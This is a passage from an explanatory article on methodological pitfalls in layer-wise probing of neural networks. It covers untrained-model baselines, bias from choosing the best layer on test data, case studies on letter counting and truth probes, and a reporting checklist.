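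An untrained model with the same architecture provides another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan. The paper warns that probing and several other methods can produce explanations of randomly initialized networks that are as plausible as those of trained ones. Probes can succeed on a random network because different inputs still produce different activations, and some of the network's thousands of random features will help the probe.

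Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, show how much comparison with an untrained model can matter, though their models process recordings of brain activity instead of text. On sleep staging and on emotion recognition, the untrained version did at least as well as the trained one for three of six models. In one model, an early layer beat the output layer by 0.202 AUROC, but the untrained copy showed the same peak, so training hadn't produced it. Two random initializations of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115, so researchers should compare against several initializations.

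For language models, the embedding is also a useful baseline. Acharya and colleagues could read three spelling properties from a word's own tokens in all 16 models, but about 70% of the signal above the floor was already in the embedding. Reporting only the accuracy at layer 10 would credit the layers with information that comes from the embedding.

### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, the reported score is too high on average, even if each probe's score is unbiased.

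Suppose a model has 48 layers, a probe's true accuracy is 0.70 at all of them, and the test set has 100 items. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}}\approx0.046 .$$

If the errors at different layers were independent, the largest of 48 would on average be about 2.23 standard errors above the true value. The expected best score is therefore

$$0.70+2.23\times0.046\approx0.80 .$$

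The researcher would report 80% accuracy at, say, layer 31, although layer 31 is no better than any other.

Real layers aren't independent. The probes share the same test items, and neighbouring layers have similar states, so they tend to get the same items wrong. A difficult set of items lowers the whole curve instead of creating a peak. If every pair of layers has errors with correlation $\rho$, the expected best score is approximately

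$$0.70+2.23\times0.046\times\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

This gives 0.77 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.73 for 0.9. In practice, the correlation is lower between distant layers than between neighbours.

A researcher can solve this by fitting the probes on a training set, picking the layer with the best score on a validation set, and measuring only that layer on the test set. In the example, that layer's validation score will still be about 0.80 if the layers are independent, but its expected test score is 0.70 because the choice no longer depends on the test items.

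Mann and colleagues did this with a 60/20/20 split and used the test data only once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares all 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data, without using the separate evaluation sets.

The bias from choosing a layer on test data varies in size between studies. Acharya and colleagues compared 12 layers with 800 examples per task, and the best layer scored only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than a layer chosen on held-out data. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, the difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of their 36 cases, an intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer.

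Bias from the test set doesn't explain all of that difference, because selecting on a validation set can also give a poor layer. For one model, the layer selected this way scored 0.139 below the output layer on the test data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The usual validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, which then did little better than chance on most evaluations. For its main results, the study selected layers 22 and 36 on role-play data, but scores at layer 36 ranged from 0.000 to 0.956. Choosing a layer on held-out data removes the upward bias, but it finds a good layer only if those data resemble the data on which the probe will be used.

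Choosing layers after seeing the results distorts claims about where a property first appears. If a researcher tests 20 layers that contain no signal, each at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one layer appears significant. Correlation between the tests lowers this chance, but a single significant early layer is still weak evidence that the property appears early.

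### Studies in which the layer changes the conclusion

Letter counting shows how much a conclusion can depend on the layer and the token position. Datta and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers at the last token of the word. But a probe on Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The base models' own answers were close to the 33% accuracy expected from guessing.

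A probe at the word would suggest that the models can count letters, even though they seem unable to when they answer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the count early and that a few late components suppress it. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one across layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", the last two layers accounted for most of the increase in this gap.

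This measurement doesn't establish suppression. The researchers included only prompts that the model got wrong, so at the last layer its answer must be more probable than the correct one. In earlier layers, the logit lens may give almost no probability to either number, so the gap would start near zero and widen near the output even if no component suppressed the correct count. Patching provides more direct evidence, because restoring the clean output of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B made the result 10–15% worse, which suggests that this head does suppress the right answer.

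Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller gap between probes and answers. When they gave models three examples and used the counting tasks without shortcuts, the probe's accuracy at the answer position was about 0.10 to 0.15 higher than the model's. The two studies used different prompts and positions, so shortcuts may explain only part of the difference.

Their results on other spelling tasks depend even more clearly on depth. They compared a prompt asking for a word's last letter with a sentence that only mentions the word. Asking the question made the letter easier to read at the answer position, and this effect grew with model size. The growth came entirely from later layers, with no trend in the first quarter of the network. Whether a researcher finds that the effect grows with model size therefore depends on which layers they probe.

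In the smallest model, the word's last letter was harder to read at the answer position (0.257 above the floor) than at the word itself (0.307). In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it was easier to read at the answer position (0.434) than at the word (0.344). The answer position gets all its information about the word through the word's tokens, so Phi-4 can't have gained information about the letter from anywhere else. It may have combined information from several tokens or put the letter into a form that a linear probe reads more easily.

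A probe can also succeed at an early layer by detecting particular words. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias on GPT-2 small and BERT. The best layer was 1 or 2 in five of the eight combinations of model and bias type, and the last layer was never the best. The paper attributes this to particular words supplying much of the evidence for bias in these texts. On an easier dataset, probes at every layer scored almost perfectly, so the results could not show which layers were better.

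The best layer for detecting truth or deception depends on the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that directions separating true from false statements emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and later ones for reasoning. A simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct also changed how well the probes generalized. The lie detectors that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested on Llama 3.3 70B used layers ranging from 18 to 36 for the main results. Failure at one layer on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model has no general representation of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, and it leaves open whether those models use them.

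The choice of layer doesn't transfer reliably between models either. In the logit-lens readings by Mann and colleagues, the signal for the correct answer peaked at layer 24 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 18 in PaliGemma and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. As a share of total depth, the peaks in LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma are close (75% and 78%), but the peak in Qwen2-VL is much later (96%).

Da Silva and colleagues found similar variation in two steering methods that earlier studies had tested on only a few models. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples, and a task vector is the whole state from one such prompt. Each is meant to make a model perform the task without examples. The researchers tried every layer in up to 36 models from 14 families. Results varied widely, and some models gained little or nothing even after extensive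 tuning. A layer that works in one model is therefore at best a place to start searching in another.

Two models that give similar answers may not work alike. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from reading-comprehension prompts and compared the effects across eleven models. The median $r^2$ between pairs of models was 0.72 for their answers but 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. The study didn't compare layers, but its results are another reason to limit a claim to the model tested.

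### Rewording a null result

Suppose a study of athletes' names in a 48-layer model reports "no trace of the sport before layer 20". That claim is too strong, because the full prompt already determines the sport and a later layer retrieves it. The study can only report that its method didn't find the sport at the position it tested.

A probe may fail to beat chance at a layer because the test sample was too small. Suppose a probe predicts which of two equally common sports an athlete plays, and its true accuracy at layer 10 is 55%. A test on 100 athletes will detect the difference from chance only about a quarter of the time, while a test on 1,000 will detect it about 94% of the time. A strict accuracy threshold, such as the 99% required of the R-lens probes, also makes the information seem to appear at a later layer.

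With enough data, the right wording depends on which explanation further tests support. The layers and results in this table are hypothetical.

| Explanation | Supporting result | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Different coordinates | A probe trained at layer 20 fails at layer 8, but one trained at layer 8 succeeds there | "The direction that identifies the sport at layer 20 does not identify it at earlier layers. Probes trained separately at each layer find the sport from layer 8." |
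| Unfinished word assembly | The delay occurs only for names split into many tokens | "For names of five or more tokens, the sport is not linearly readable at the last token before layer 20. For two-token names, it is readable from layer 8." |
| Failure of the reading method | More training data, standardized activations or a small nonlinear probe recovers the sport | "A linear probe trained on 200 athletes did not find the sport before layer 20. A probe trained on 2,000 found it at layer 8." |

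Training a fresh probe at each layer largely rules out the first explanation. The second would be surprising at layer 20, because word assembly is normally over by then. The third is the hardest to exclude, because a better probe might always exist.

If fresh probes fail, short names show the same delay, and patching the state before layer 20 has no effect, the study can support a stronger claim: "We found no linearly readable representation of the sport at this position before layer 20, and no sign that later layers use one." The patching test should again use two athletes who share a surname, so that a patch can't succeed just by replacing the name.

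### A reporting checklist

- **The model, layer, total number of layers and token position.** "Layer 20" is near the end of a 24-layer model and early in an 80-layer one, and the same property can become readable at different layers at different positions.
- **Accuracy at every layer, including the embedding, with error bars.** Readers can then see whether the best layer stands out and how much of the signal was in the input.
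- **The data used to choose the layer.** Without this, readers can't tell whether the best score includes a selection bias.
- **Results for random labels, simple input features and several untrained models.** Each addresses a different problem: memorization, shortcuts in the data, and features that the architecture provides without training.
- **The type of probe and the number of training examples.** A property that needs a nonlinear probe or thousands of examples is less accessible than one that a small linear probe can find.
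- **Which of the four claims the study makes.** A probe alone supports only the first two, and a claim about use needs an intervention at the same layer and position.
- **For a null result, a property that the same probe can find at the same layer.** If a probe trained on equally many examples can identify the athlete's surname but not the sport, the failure is less likely to come from a faulty setup or too little data.
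- **Results across different data splits and, for general claims, several models.** A single split can favour one layer by chance, and the best layer in one model may be a poor choice in another.
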